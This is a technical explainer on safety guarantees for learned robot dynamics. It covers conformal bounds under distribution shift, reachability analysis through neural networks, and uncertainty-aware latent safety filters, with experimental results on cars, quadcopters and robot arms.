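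With exchangeable data, a swap doesn't change the distribution of the scores, so the sum is zero. Otherwise, coverage can fall by up to that sum. If the scores are independent, the i-th distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the i-th score and the new score.

Barber and colleagues aimed for 90 per cent coverage on 2.5 years of Australian electricity data. They got 85.2 per cent without weights and 89.0 per cent with weights that favoured recent data.

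Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the error distribution changes gradually across states and actions, by a total-variation distance of at most ε per unit of distance. The loss of coverage is then at most 2ε times the weighted average distance to the calibration points. If every calibration point is at distance 5 and ε = 0.02, a 90 per cent bound might hold only 71 per cent of the time. Weighting helps when some of the calibration points are close by, but it barely reduces the loss in this example because they are all equally far away.

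Over a plan of T steps, the losses add up:

$$\Pr[\text{all } T \text{ errors stay within their bounds}] \;\ge\; 1-\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Bigl(\alpha_k + 2\sum_i \tilde w_i^{k}\, d_{TV}(S_i,S_k) + \gamma_k\Bigr)$$

Sᵢ and S_k are now the distributions of the single scores at calibration point i and at planned step k. The term γₖ grows with the width of the tube, because the robot may be anywhere inside it. If all errors stay within their bounds, the robot also satisfies its constraints.

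The experiments used plans of 15 steps with α_k = 0.1/15, which gives a guaranteed probability of 90 per cent if there is no shift. If the other two terms together subtract 1 percentage point per step, the guaranteed probability falls to 75 per cent. Each replanning step lowers it further. Even without shift, it reaches zero after 150 steps, which is 7.5 seconds at the quadcopter model's 0.05-second steps, though the true probability may be much higher.

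Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) avoid this addition in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* by scoring whole trajectories. They draw many planning problems and, for each, record the largest gap between the predicted and actual paths over all control sequences that solve the problem in the model. A quantile of these gaps gives the radius by which they enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal. Because the score covers every such sequence, it stays valid when the margin leads to a more cautious plan, so the margin doesn't cause a policy-induced shift. In practice, they can run only some of the sequences. The guarantee is also an average over problems from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a robot that leaves that distribution.

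### Whether anyone can know the loss

The robot can compute the share of the weight at infinity before it acts, but it cannot compute the total-variation distances. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls these distances population quantities, meaning they are properties of the true distributions, one of which is the distribution of an error that hasn't happened yet. Barber and colleagues think a rough idea of the shift is enough to choose sensible weights, but they leave open whether data can show that coverage will hold in a given case.

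Any assumed value for ε still has to be justified. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) offers a test for a similar constant in time-series forecasting, but the test gives only a lower confidence bound. Data can give only a lower confidence bound for a Lipschitz constant too. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate ε only for a toy problem whose error distributions they chose themselves.

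For the simulated car, ε would have to be below 0.0005 to keep the loss below 1 per cent per step. A state and action in the middle of the sampled range is about 10 units from a typical calibration point, mainly because speed, turn rate and acceleration each run from −10 to 10. The experiments used ρ = 0.97, which favours near points so weakly that the weighted average distance is also about 10. The loss could therefore be as high as 20ε per step. A smaller ρ would reduce the loss, but it would also make the bound infinite sooner.

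The assumption of gradual change also fits badly with the paper's deterministic systems. Such a system has one model error at a given state and action, so its score there is fixed. Two different fixed scores have a total-variation distance of 1, even if the errors differ by only a millimetre. Taken literally, the assumption therefore fails for any useful ε. It is more plausible for machines with random disturbances.

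The proof also requires the robot's states and actions to be independent of the calibration data. But the planner uses bounds computed from those data and favours plans with narrow tubes, so it may steer the robot towards places where the recorded errors happened to be small.

A change in the dynamics violates the assumption, which allows no difference at distance zero. The old recordings keep their full weight, so the bound stays narrow until the car has recorded enough new errors.

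### The car and the quadcopter

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated car with four state variables (two position coordinates, heading and speed) and a quadcopter with twelve. They compared it with a planner that used the learned model without margins, and with a version of their method that replaced the learned ellipsoid with a sphere. The table gives successful runs and, in brackets, the average closest distance to the obstacle's centre.

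| Test | No margins | Sphere | Learned ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car inside its training data | 10 of 10 (1.152 m) | 10 of 10 (1.202 m) | 10 of 10 (1.207 m) |
| Car crossing a gap in its data | 8 of 10 (1.315 m) | 9 of 10 (1.376 m) | 10 of 10 (1.464 m) |
| Quadcopter passing through an untrained shell | 4 of 10 (0.804 m) | no result | 8 of 10 (0.809 m) |

In the second test, the training data left out a 4 m wide strip that the car had to cross. Inside the strip, the simulator pulled the steering towards the obstacle and made the car speed up. The learned ellipsoids grew in the direction of travel, and the car kept further from the obstacle. All ten runs succeeded, which is encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

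The quadcopter had to avoid a sphere with a radius of 0.8 m. A shell 0.2 m thick around the sphere contained no training data, and the quadcopter fell slightly faster there than the model predicted. It passed within about a centimetre of the sphere on average, with or without margins. One of the ellipsoid's two failures was numerical and caused no collision. Srinivasan and colleagues take the other as a sign that the tubes may need to expand faster.

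In another test, the error bound failed at first. The training data covered only positions at least 6 m to either side of the obstacle's centre, and the car then drove entirely within the gap between them. Its early prediction errors fell outside the predicted ellipsoids, but later ones fell inside as the car recorded more errors. This happened faster with 2,250 calibration points than with 4,250, as expected, because it takes fewer large errors to raise a high quantile of a smaller set. If all points counted equally, about 15 new errors larger than any on record would raise the 99.33 per cent bound to their level in the smaller set, compared with about 28 in the larger one. The car still reached its goal reliably, but its safety was not guaranteed while the early errors exceeded their bounds.

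None of the car tests could have produced an infinite bound. With ρ = 0.97 and 10,000 calibration points, the bound becomes infinite only at a distance of about 138 from all of those points, and no two points in the sampled ranges are more than 45 apart. Going 2 m beyond the data lowers a point's weight by at most 6 per cent, so the larger margins in the gap probably came much more from the ellipsoids' shape and the new errors than from the distance weights.

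Avoiding regions outside the training data worked well when the car could drive around them. In a test with one such circular region, adding a penalty for leaving the training data reduced the average prediction error from 0.028 to 0.003 but made the path longer.

Planning took about 127 milliseconds per step for the car and 222 for the quadcopter, compared with 53 and 63 without margins. The full safety argument includes the error from approximating the learned model by a linear one, but the tested version leaves it out to save time. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this error is small in practice.

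### Switching to a fallback when the ensemble disagrees

A robot can also stop using the learned model when conditions look unfamiliar. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) does this for a car that meets a pedestrian at a crossing. Ten small networks predict the pedestrian's path, and the car normally plans around their average prediction. The car monitors the ensemble's variance in the direction where the networks disagree most, and split conformal prediction on ordinary pedestrians sets a threshold for it. When the variance exceeds the threshold, the car stops using their predictions and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed.

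The conformal guarantee limits only the rate of false alarms. An ordinary pedestrian triggers the fallback with at most the chosen probability, but an unusual one isn't guaranteed to trigger it, because all ten networks may agree on a wrong prediction.

In the hardest test, the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. The detector recognised the unusual behaviour 91.3 per cent of the time and raised false alarms 4.4 per cent of the time, close to the intended 4 per cent. The car avoided every collision. A rival method that added a conformal margin to the predictions had collisions, because its margin was based on pedestrians who did not run at the car.

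The car got past ordinary pedestrians in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 70 per cent when it always relied on the networks. When it always used the fallback, it avoided collisions but never reached its goal.

With Trajectron++, a much larger prediction model, the detector flagged 91.7 per cent of 230 altered trajectories. It also flagged 13.9 per cent of 6,230 ordinary ones, because a single time step above the threshold was enough to flag a whole trajectory.

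Contreras and colleagues' method requires knowing the pedestrian's top speed and the car's dynamics in advance. If the car's dynamics were learned instead, the fallback would need another basis.

### Assuming a limit on the shift

Weighted conformal prediction loses some coverage, and nobody can measure how much. Robust conformal prediction keeps the target coverage by enlarging the bound, but engineers have to state in advance how far the distribution can shift. The bound then holds for every distribution within that distance of the calibration distribution. This set of distributions is called an ambiguity set or ball.

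Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow every outcome to move a little and, at the same time, a small share of outcomes to change arbitrarily. Suppose there are 999 calibration errors and the target coverage is 90 per cent. Without a shift, the bound is the 900th smallest error. If every error may grow by 5 cm and 4 per cent of cases may also change completely, the bound is the 940th smallest error plus 5 cm. If 10 per cent of cases may change completely, no finite bound is possible. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) measures the shift differently but similarly restricts the possible combinations of calibration size, failure probability and shift.

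Assuming a large shift makes the robot very cautious. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to keep the assumed shift small for a car among road users whose behaviour changes. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, indicates how the road users will behave. They use a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for the observed value, then calibrate on these errors. The robust margin then only has to cover the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.

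They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other road users and ten increasingly different environments, five of which the generative model had never seen. The observable quantity was the other road users' average sideways speed. When the car planned once and followed its plan, the old calibration data led to frequent collisions, and the artificial data without a robust margin led to some. With the margin, the car was almost always safe, and coverage met the 90 per cent target in all ten environments.

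Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor. Each decision took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 artificial errors, but a simulated step lasted only an eighth of a second.

Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few trajectories recorded in the new environment or, if there are none, from the most similar environments for which they have data. The car's own dynamics must again be known, and the shift must not come from the others reacting to the car's plans, a case the researchers leave to future work.

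## Reachable sets computed through a learned model

An error bound limits how wrong one prediction can be. To decide whether a car will still be on the road in two seconds, engineers need to know where twenty such errors, one after another, could take it. Reachability analysis works this out by predicting with whole sets of states instead of single states:

1. Draw a box around every state the car might be in now.
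2. Compute a second box that contains every next state the model predicts from anywhere in the first.
3. Widen the second box on all sides by the error bound.
4. Repeat from the widened box until the end of the horizon.

If no box touches the unsafe set, no real trajectory can touch it either, provided the error bound holds for every state and action the boxes cover. The boxes must therefore stay inside the trusted region as well as on the road. The tubes in Srinivasan and colleagues' planner serve the same purpose.

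### Why the controller belongs in the analysis

Take one number, the car's sideways distance from its planned path in metres, and suppose the model is wrong by at most 0.05 per step. If the system multiplies every deviation by a, the half-width w of the box follows

$$w_{t+1} = a\,w_t + 0.05$$

Starting from an exactly known position, this gives:

| Steps | Half-width for a = 1.1 | Half-width for a = 0.9 |
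|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 2.86 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 22.1 | 0.49 |

These are the sums in the compounding bound of Asadi and colleagues, with Δ = 0.05. If the edge of the road is 1 m away, the boxes for a = 1.1 reach it at step 12, while the boxes for a = 0.9 never reach it because their half-width can't exceed 0.5 m.

The controller alone can account for this difference. Suppose that a deviation x grows to 1.1x at each step under fixed steering commands, and that a controller steers back by 0.2x. The next deviation is then 1.1x − 0.2x = 0.9x. An analysis of the car with fixed commands gives 2.86 after 20 steps, so it would reject a safe controller.

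The analysis has to match each steering correction to the deviation that produces it. If it includes only the fact that the correction lies between −0.2w and +0.2w, it has to allow for a controller that steers outwards when the car is already too far out. The factor then becomes 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3, and the half-width after 20 steps is 31.5, even wider than if the controller were left out.

### Pushing a box through a network

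When the model and the controller are neural networks, a verifier has to do this bookkeeping. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of the leading verifiers works. The verifier breaks the calculation into elementary operations. Weighted sums need no approximation, but the verifier replaces each nonlinear operation with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it, over the range of inputs that can occur.

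The ReLU, a common nonlinear operation, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs between −1 and 1, the straight line from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end lies above the curve. At an input of 0, the line gives 0.5 but the true output is 0. If the verifier splits the range at 0, the curve is straight in each half and the approximation error disappears.

Chaining these lines gives upper and lower limits on the output that are linear in the original state. The verifier can therefore combine 1.1x and −0.2x before finding the largest value, which gives 0.9 instead of 1.3. When the limits are too loose to settle a question, it splits the box and recomputes them on the smaller boxes, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. The resulting box always contains every possible output, though it may be larger than necessary.

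The excess in a computed set can build up from step to step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early tools often overestimated reachable sets considerably. The tool in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) keeps the linear relation to the starting state from one step to the next. Shen and Chou used the standard equations of a quadrotor to compare it with a tool that passes on only intervals. The interval tool was slightly faster, but up to 95 per cent of its sets became infinitely large.

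For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in all, Shen and Chou's tool computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, its sets were on average 1.37 times as large as those found by simulating 100,000 starting states, a method that can only underestimate the true set. Longer horizons remain difficult. When a quadrotor with a neural controller was tested over horizons up to five times the usual length, 42 per cent of the trajectories had infinitely large sets. Splitting the initial box reduced this to 24 per cent.

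Shen and Chou also penalize large reachable sets when they train the networks, which makes the sets much smaller and the predictions only slightly less accurate. A planner that uses the tool ran about ten times per second on a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block. But they state that the guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics". The boxes cover uncertainty about the starting state but not the model's own error, so step 3 of the recipe still needs a bound on that error from elsewhere, and they suggest conformal prediction.

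### Measuring the error after many steps

A conformal bound is hard to use in step 3 because it holds with some probability for states like those in the calibration data, while step 3 needs a bound for every state in the box. Engineers can avoid this problem by calibrating whole rollouts. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) train a network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state and compute the network's reachable sets. They then compare its predictions with fresh trajectories and widen the sets by a conformal bound on the difference. The error measured at time step 20 already includes the error accumulated over earlier steps, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by 1.1 or 0.9.

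Hashemi and colleagues calibrate only the largest scaled error along each trajectory, so 19 calibration trajectories are enough for a finite 95 per cent bound. An earlier version separately calibrated every coordinate at every step, which would need at least 23,999 trajectories for 12 coordinates and 100 steps. Their extension to distribution shift, like other robust conformal methods, requires the user to specify the size of the shift in advance.

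The calibration data usually come from a different controller than the one engineers want to check. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of this mismatch for linear systems. Its method computes the set of states the model predicts under every permitted input, and calibrates only the gap between prediction and reality. Part of that gap is noise, which doesn't depend on the controller, and the rest is model error. A new controller therefore changes the gap only to the extent that the model is wrong.

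Average coverage stayed above 99 per cent when the controller and starting states changed after calibration, although the theorem applies only to the original ones. Sets calibrated directly on the recorded states lost coverage under the same changes. Like the careless analysis above, the method allows for every permitted input at every step, so feedback can't shrink the sets.

A calibrated set can also entirely miss a rare trajectory, such as a skid, that a true reachable set would contain. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a calibrated set contains a new trajectory with the chosen probability but need not be close to the set of all possible trajectories.

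### Training a policy against its reachable sets

If a policy's reachable sets touch the unsafe set, engineers can look for a better policy. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) make this search part of training in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. Their method, ReCORS, works with unknown dynamics that may be random and need not be smooth.

ReCORS first trains the dynamics model on runs with random actions. In each later round, it collects runs with the current policy and continues training the model on them, so that the training data includes the states this policy visits. Training gives more weight to errors in the state variables that the safety limits depend on.

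The conformal bound applies to the prediction after t steps. The model and the policy together predict a trajectory from a known initial state, and calibration on 1,000 real runs gives a margin for each step. A new run should have a 90 per cent chance of staying within all of these margins. The reachable set at step t is all states within that step's margin of the predicted state. Since each prediction starts from a single state, there is no need to propagate a box of states through the network, and simple safety limits on position or angle can be checked by comparing numbers.

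Conformal margins come from sorting errors, which gives no gradient to train on. ReCORS therefore trains another network to estimate the margin for each state and action. The policy learns from the ordinary reward and a safety loss, which measures how far the worst set crosses a safety limit. A policy can reduce this loss by staying away from the limits or by staying where the model predicts well. Training starts with a short horizon and extends it by one step whenever all the sets are safe and coverage is high enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

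To certify the finished policy, Ma and colleagues draw N = 2,000 new initial states and compute the share p whose reachable sets are all safe. They prove that the policy stays safe over the whole horizon with a probability of at least

$$\left(p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

where α = 0.1 is the permitted miss rate of the margins and δ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky draw of initial states. Even if every initial state passes, this is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.83. No policy could get a certificate above 83 per cent with these settings. A 99 per cent certificate would need, for example, α and δ of 0.3 per cent and about 200,000 initial states, all of which would have to pass.

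The theorem also assumes that the 90 per cent holds for every initial state. Split conformal prediction guarantees it only on average, so the misses could be concentrated in the states that passed the check. When nearly all states pass, relying on the average guarantee lowers the certificate only slightly. One can subtract α from the first factor instead of multiplying it by 1 − α, and the highest possible certificate falls from 82.9 to 82.6 per cent.

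Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other safe-learning methods in seven simulated settings, including a cart balancing a pole, a car following a lane, quadrotors avoiding obstacles and a car with 72 observed quantities. On the cart, none of the other methods had a useful certificate beyond 20 steps (1 second), while ReCORS had one for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds).

Two of the other methods matched ReCORS's certificates on the quadrotors, but mainly because their drones had learned to hover in place, which earned almost no reward. In other settings, some methods earned more reward than ReCORS but were much less safe. ReCORS policies also rarely violated the limits over horizons much longer than the certified ones.

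In ReCORS, the policy doesn't use the calibrated margins while it runs, so the margins can't change the behaviour they were meant to cover. The certificate holds for the policy that produced the calibration runs, for starting states from the same distribution and for the stated number of steps. Engineers can use it to decide whether to deploy a policy or begin a run from a given state. It doesn't directly support a decision in the middle of a run, because by then the state no longer comes from the initial distribution. ReCORS also requires the machine to observe its full state, whereas some camera-based methods learn reachability in a latent space.

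### Planners too large to verify

Many robots now plan with generative models, such as diffusion models or models that read images and text. These have millions of parameters, but verifiers give useful reachable sets only for controllers of a few hundred neurons. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) therefore verifies a small network, with at most 100 neurons, that steers the robot along one finished plan at a time, rather than the planner itself. The verifier handles all 100 steps, including the feedback, in a single calculation, which gives tighter sets than going step by step.

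| System | Duration of plan | Computation, exact equations | Computation, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 10 s | 101 s | 52 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane (6 state variables) | 5 s | 123 s | 60 s |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions (12 state variables) | 5 s | 2,153 s | not tested |

Computing the reachable sets for five seconds of flight takes 36 minutes, so the robot can't do it in the air. Nath and colleagues instead compute a library of certified plans in advance. During operation, the planner proposes a plan and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. If the obstacles have moved, checking the stored sets against their new positions takes about 0.12 seconds, which is fast enough to block unsafe plans before the robot sets off.

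In the planar test, 78.5 per cent of 126 plans from a diffusion model were safe when the quadcopter executed them directly, and 94.4 per cent were safe with the tracking controller. Every plan in the library is safe from all the starting states considered if disturbances stay within their assumed limits. A real wheeled robot following plans from a vision-language model also stayed inside its computed sets.

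Reachable sets can reveal dangers that simulation rarely finds. In another quadcopter test, a million random simulations produced seven collisions, while the reachable set overlapped the obstacle on the first attempt. An overlap doesn't prove that a collision is possible, because the set may be too large. For a neural planner with 756 neurons, the computed sets grew without limit even though the real trajectories stayed close together.

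Nath and colleagues assume the limits on the disturbances are known beforehand. For the wheeled robot, they used the same limits with the learned model as with the exact equations, which suggests that they added nothing for the learned model's error. If so, the certificate applies only to the learned model of the robot. Applying it to the real robot would require including a measured or proven bound on the model's error as an additional disturbance.

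### A safe set learned in flight

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, had already combined reachability with an error bound learned from the machine's own data. They computed the safety value function of a quadrotor moving up and down in a room by working backwards from failure. The model consisted of simple equations for height and vertical speed, plus an unknown extra acceleration that could vary with the state. A Gaussian process estimated this acceleration from the difference between measured and predicted acceleration, and its 95 per cent interval served as the error bound.

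The computation assumes that the disturbance always pushes in the worst direction. Suppose full thrust decelerates a falling quadrotor at 5 m/s² and the disturbance can reduce that by 1.5 m/s². A quadrotor falling at 2 m/s then needs 57 cm to stop instead of 40 cm, so the safe controller has to take over 17 cm higher. Above that height, a learning algorithm may apply any control input.

Recomputing the safe set took about two seconds, and the bound could turn out to be wrong in the meantime. Fisac and colleagues therefore kept updating the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lay within the bound. If this probability fell below a threshold, the safe controller took over even in the middle of the safe set. This check gives only a local guarantee that, with at least the threshold probability, the computed safety value will not fall at that moment.

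They tested the framework in three flights:

- *An untrained controller.* The quadrotor started in mid-air with all its control weights at zero and went into free fall. The safe controller caught it just above the floor and kept intervening. After about 60 seconds the learning controller could roughly follow its target height, and the quadrotor never crashed.
- *A bound learned from too little data.* The quadrotor replaced a cautious initial bound of ±1.5 m/s² with one learned from its first 10 seconds of flight. The new safe set was too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the new bound, and the safe controller kept the quadrotor away from the floor until 20 seconds of data gave a better bound.
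- *A fan.* A second quadrotor flew with a bound of ±2 m/s², which was ample until someone switched on a fan near the floor. Without the check on the bound, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it stayed out of the disturbed air.

In the second flight, the reachability computation produced a safe set that was too large, then a better one after only the disturbance bound changed. The one-dimensional example also depends on its error bound. If the true error is 0.1 per step instead of the assumed 0.05, the half-width after 20 steps with feedback should be 0.88 instead of 0.44, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. Reachability carries forward an error bound that engineers supply, so its guarantee depends on that bound being correct.

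## Camera-based safety filters and ensembles that agree on wrong predictions

Fisac and colleagues could compute a safe set for their quadrotor because they only needed to model height, vertical speed and one unknown disturbance. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets can't be described with so few variables. A camera shows clearly when the sweets have spilled, but engineers would struggle to write equations for how the bag, the sweets and the gripper move together. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore computed reachability in the latent space of a world model, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They call the result a latent safety filter.

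### Reachability in imagination

Engineers build the filter in four steps:

1. They record camera images and actions, including some failures, and train a world model on them. Its encoder turns each image into a latent state z, and its dynamics model predicts the next latent state for any action.
2. They label the images that show a failure and train a classifier ℓ(z), which should be negative for those images and positive for the rest.
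3. They train a safety value function V and a safety policy by trial and error inside the world model, without moving the robot again.
4. During operation, the world model predicts where the proposed action leads. If V is above a small threshold there, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

The value function should satisfy

$$V(z) = \min\bigl\{\,\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\,\bigr\}$$

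where z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for action a. As before, V is the smallest margin ahead if the robot always takes its best action, but now only according to the world model. The latent state can have 544 numbers or more, far too many for an exact solution on a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates V from imagined rollouts. In a test with a simulated car, each rollout started from a recorded image and stopped after 25 steps, because longer ones drifted too far from the data.

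In another simulated task, a robot arm lifted a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. During one failed attempt, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 attempts, a red block fell in 20 per cent with the filter, compared with 36 per cent without it.

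A policy trained on bad examples controlled a real robot arm as it lifted an open bag of Skittles. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out.

For the simulated car, which had to avoid a round obstacle, it is known exactly which starting states allow the car to stay safe. The filter received only images and the car's heading, but it kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs that started from such states. A filter given the car's true position did so in 246.

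### Hallucinated safe outcomes

The filter uses the world model's predictions both to learn the value function and to judge each action. Nakamura and colleagues therefore say that the robot can only try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

They tested this by replaying an unsafe lifting motion with unfamiliar bags. The filter still prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bag as similar to the Skittles bag, but that the dynamics model could not predict how it would move.

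Gaps in the data sometimes make the filter too cautious. When the car's world model was trained without any right turns, the filter treated every state that required one as unsafe. Gaps can also make the filter too permissive, which is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a car that must avoid two regions, one of which no car entered in the recorded data. When the world model simulates driving into that region, the simulated car jumps to a safe place elsewhere. The value function learns that this route is safe, and the filter lets the car drive into the region.

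Researchers call a prediction a hallucination when it looks plausible but doesn't match what would happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on video from 200 simulated tasks and found that its hallucinations were concentrated where data was sparse. In the video game Pong, for example, the model sometimes moved the ball back into play after a point.

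A hallucination can also make the fallback choose an unsafe action. The safety policy picks the action with the highest predicted safety value, so it too tends to exploit the world model's errors, choosing actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

### How UNISafe treats uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues propose UNISafe, a filter that counts unreliable predictions as failures, as Dyna-SAuR does for measured states. They train the world model, freeze it, and then train an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car). Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next latent state from the current latent state and the action. Training several copies of the world model instead would take a lot of computation, and it gave slightly worse results in their car test.

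UNISafe measures how much the members disagree with the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

$$D = H\Bigl(\tfrac1K\sum_{k} p_k\Bigr) - \tfrac1K\sum_{k} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

Here p₁ to p_K are the members' predicted distributions and H is an entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. The first term is the entropy of the members' average distribution and reflects the total uncertainty. The second is the average noise that the members predict. The difference represents epistemic uncertainty.

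Suppose two members predict a single latent number, each with a standard deviation of 1. D is 0 if their means are equal, 0.38 if the means are 2 apart, and 0.69, almost the maximum for two members, if they are 6 apart. If both standard deviations are 3, means that are 2 apart give a D of only 0.05, because the noise could easily explain the difference. D cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members, which is 1.61 for five, so it shows that the members disagree but not how large the error is.

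The uncertainty score must depend on the action as well as the state. In the car test, a filter whose detector checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar classed 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe. Hallucinated outcomes usually look familiar, so the predicted state alone gives little warning.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε for D. In a block-stacking task, Seo and colleagues set aside 100 trajectories. For each trajectory, they found the value that D stayed below in 95 per cent of steps. They set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. They didn't use the largest D in each trajectory because noise pushed that threshold so high that too many unfamiliar transitions passed.

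The threshold then enters the definition of failure. UNISafe replaces the classifier's output with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\bigl\{\,\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - D)\,\bigr\}$$

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if the prediction that led to the state was too uncertain. The value function and safety policy then learn from imagined rollouts as before. They now avoid states from which the robot can't help entering unfamiliar territory, as well as states from which it can't avoid a known failure.

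During operation, UNISafe encodes the current image and checks the proposed action. The safety policy takes over if D exceeds ε for that action or if the safety value of the predicted next state is too low. If D exceeds ε even for the safety policy's own action, Seo and colleagues say the robot should halt and ask for human help. When they tried this with a real arm playing Jenga, a new colour on one block did not trigger a halt, but larger changes in the image did.

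### Results on blocks, a car and a Jenga tower

In the simulated block task, the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories. Each filter then supervised the same policy from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
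| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the members' means instead of D | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but it intervened about five times as often. Fewer than half of the avoided failures became successes, and the rest became unfinished attempts. The last row shows the effect of using plain variance as the measure, which does not separate disagreement from noise. The robot failed slightly less often but got much less done.

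The plain filter can increase failures. A second policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, failed in 44 per cent of attempts without a filter, 51 per cent with the plain filter and 15 per cent with UNISafe. This fits the concern that a fallback may exploit hallucinations. With UNISafe, 28 per cent of the policy's attempts were left unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could replace the filter. They trained a policy whose reward fell as D rose, and it still failed in 63 per cent of attempts. Adding the UNISafe filter to this policy lowered the failure rate to 26 per cent.

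The exact safe set was known for the simulated car, so each filter's judgement could be compared with it. The training data contained 1,000 careful trajectories, which avoided every state from which a crash was inevitable, and 50 random ones. The plain filter classed 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassed 5 per cent. From 181 difficult starts in which the car faced the obstacle, UNISafe's policy kept it safe 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the plain filter's policy. Across all safe starts, the two policies kept the car safe almost equally often (97 and 98 per cent).

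The benefit depends on how much the data leaves out. With no random trajectories, the plain filter did no better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 0.50, while UNISafe reached 0.84. With 1,000 random trajectories, both reached 0.97. These results also relied on the car's true position from the simulator. Seo and colleagues used it during training to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map, because that area was safe but unfamiliar.

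In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower. The world model had learned from 720 trajectories, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had brought the tower down. They gave the plain filter a more cautious value threshold because it tended to overestimate safety. Even so, 82 per cent of the replays failed again with the plain filter, compared with 8 per cent with UNISafe.

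However, the test replayed only bad attempts, so it doesn't measure how often UNISafe would block a good one. The replayed commands also couldn't adapt to the filter's corrections the way a person or a policy would. The blocks in the tower were always arranged nearly the same way as in training.

### A guarantee that limits false alarms

The conformal threshold guarantees that if a new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent, at least 95 per cent of its steps will have a D no higher than ε. In the worst case, false alarms would affect every step in 5 per cent of trajectories and 5 per cent of the steps in the others, which averages 9.75 per cent of familiar steps. The Jenga test used 90 per cent for both levels, which raises this limit to 19 per cent.

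As with the pedestrian detector of Contreras and colleagues, this limits only false alarms, not the more dangerous error of passing an unfamiliar action, which may bring down the tower. The calibration data contains only familiar transitions, so it can't be used to estimate how many unfamiliar ones would pass.

The guarantee would hold even if the uncertainty score were useless. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 replaced D. Calibration would set ε slightly above 0.95, and familiar trajectories would stay below it as guaranteed, but so would more than 95 per cent of unfamiliar transitions.

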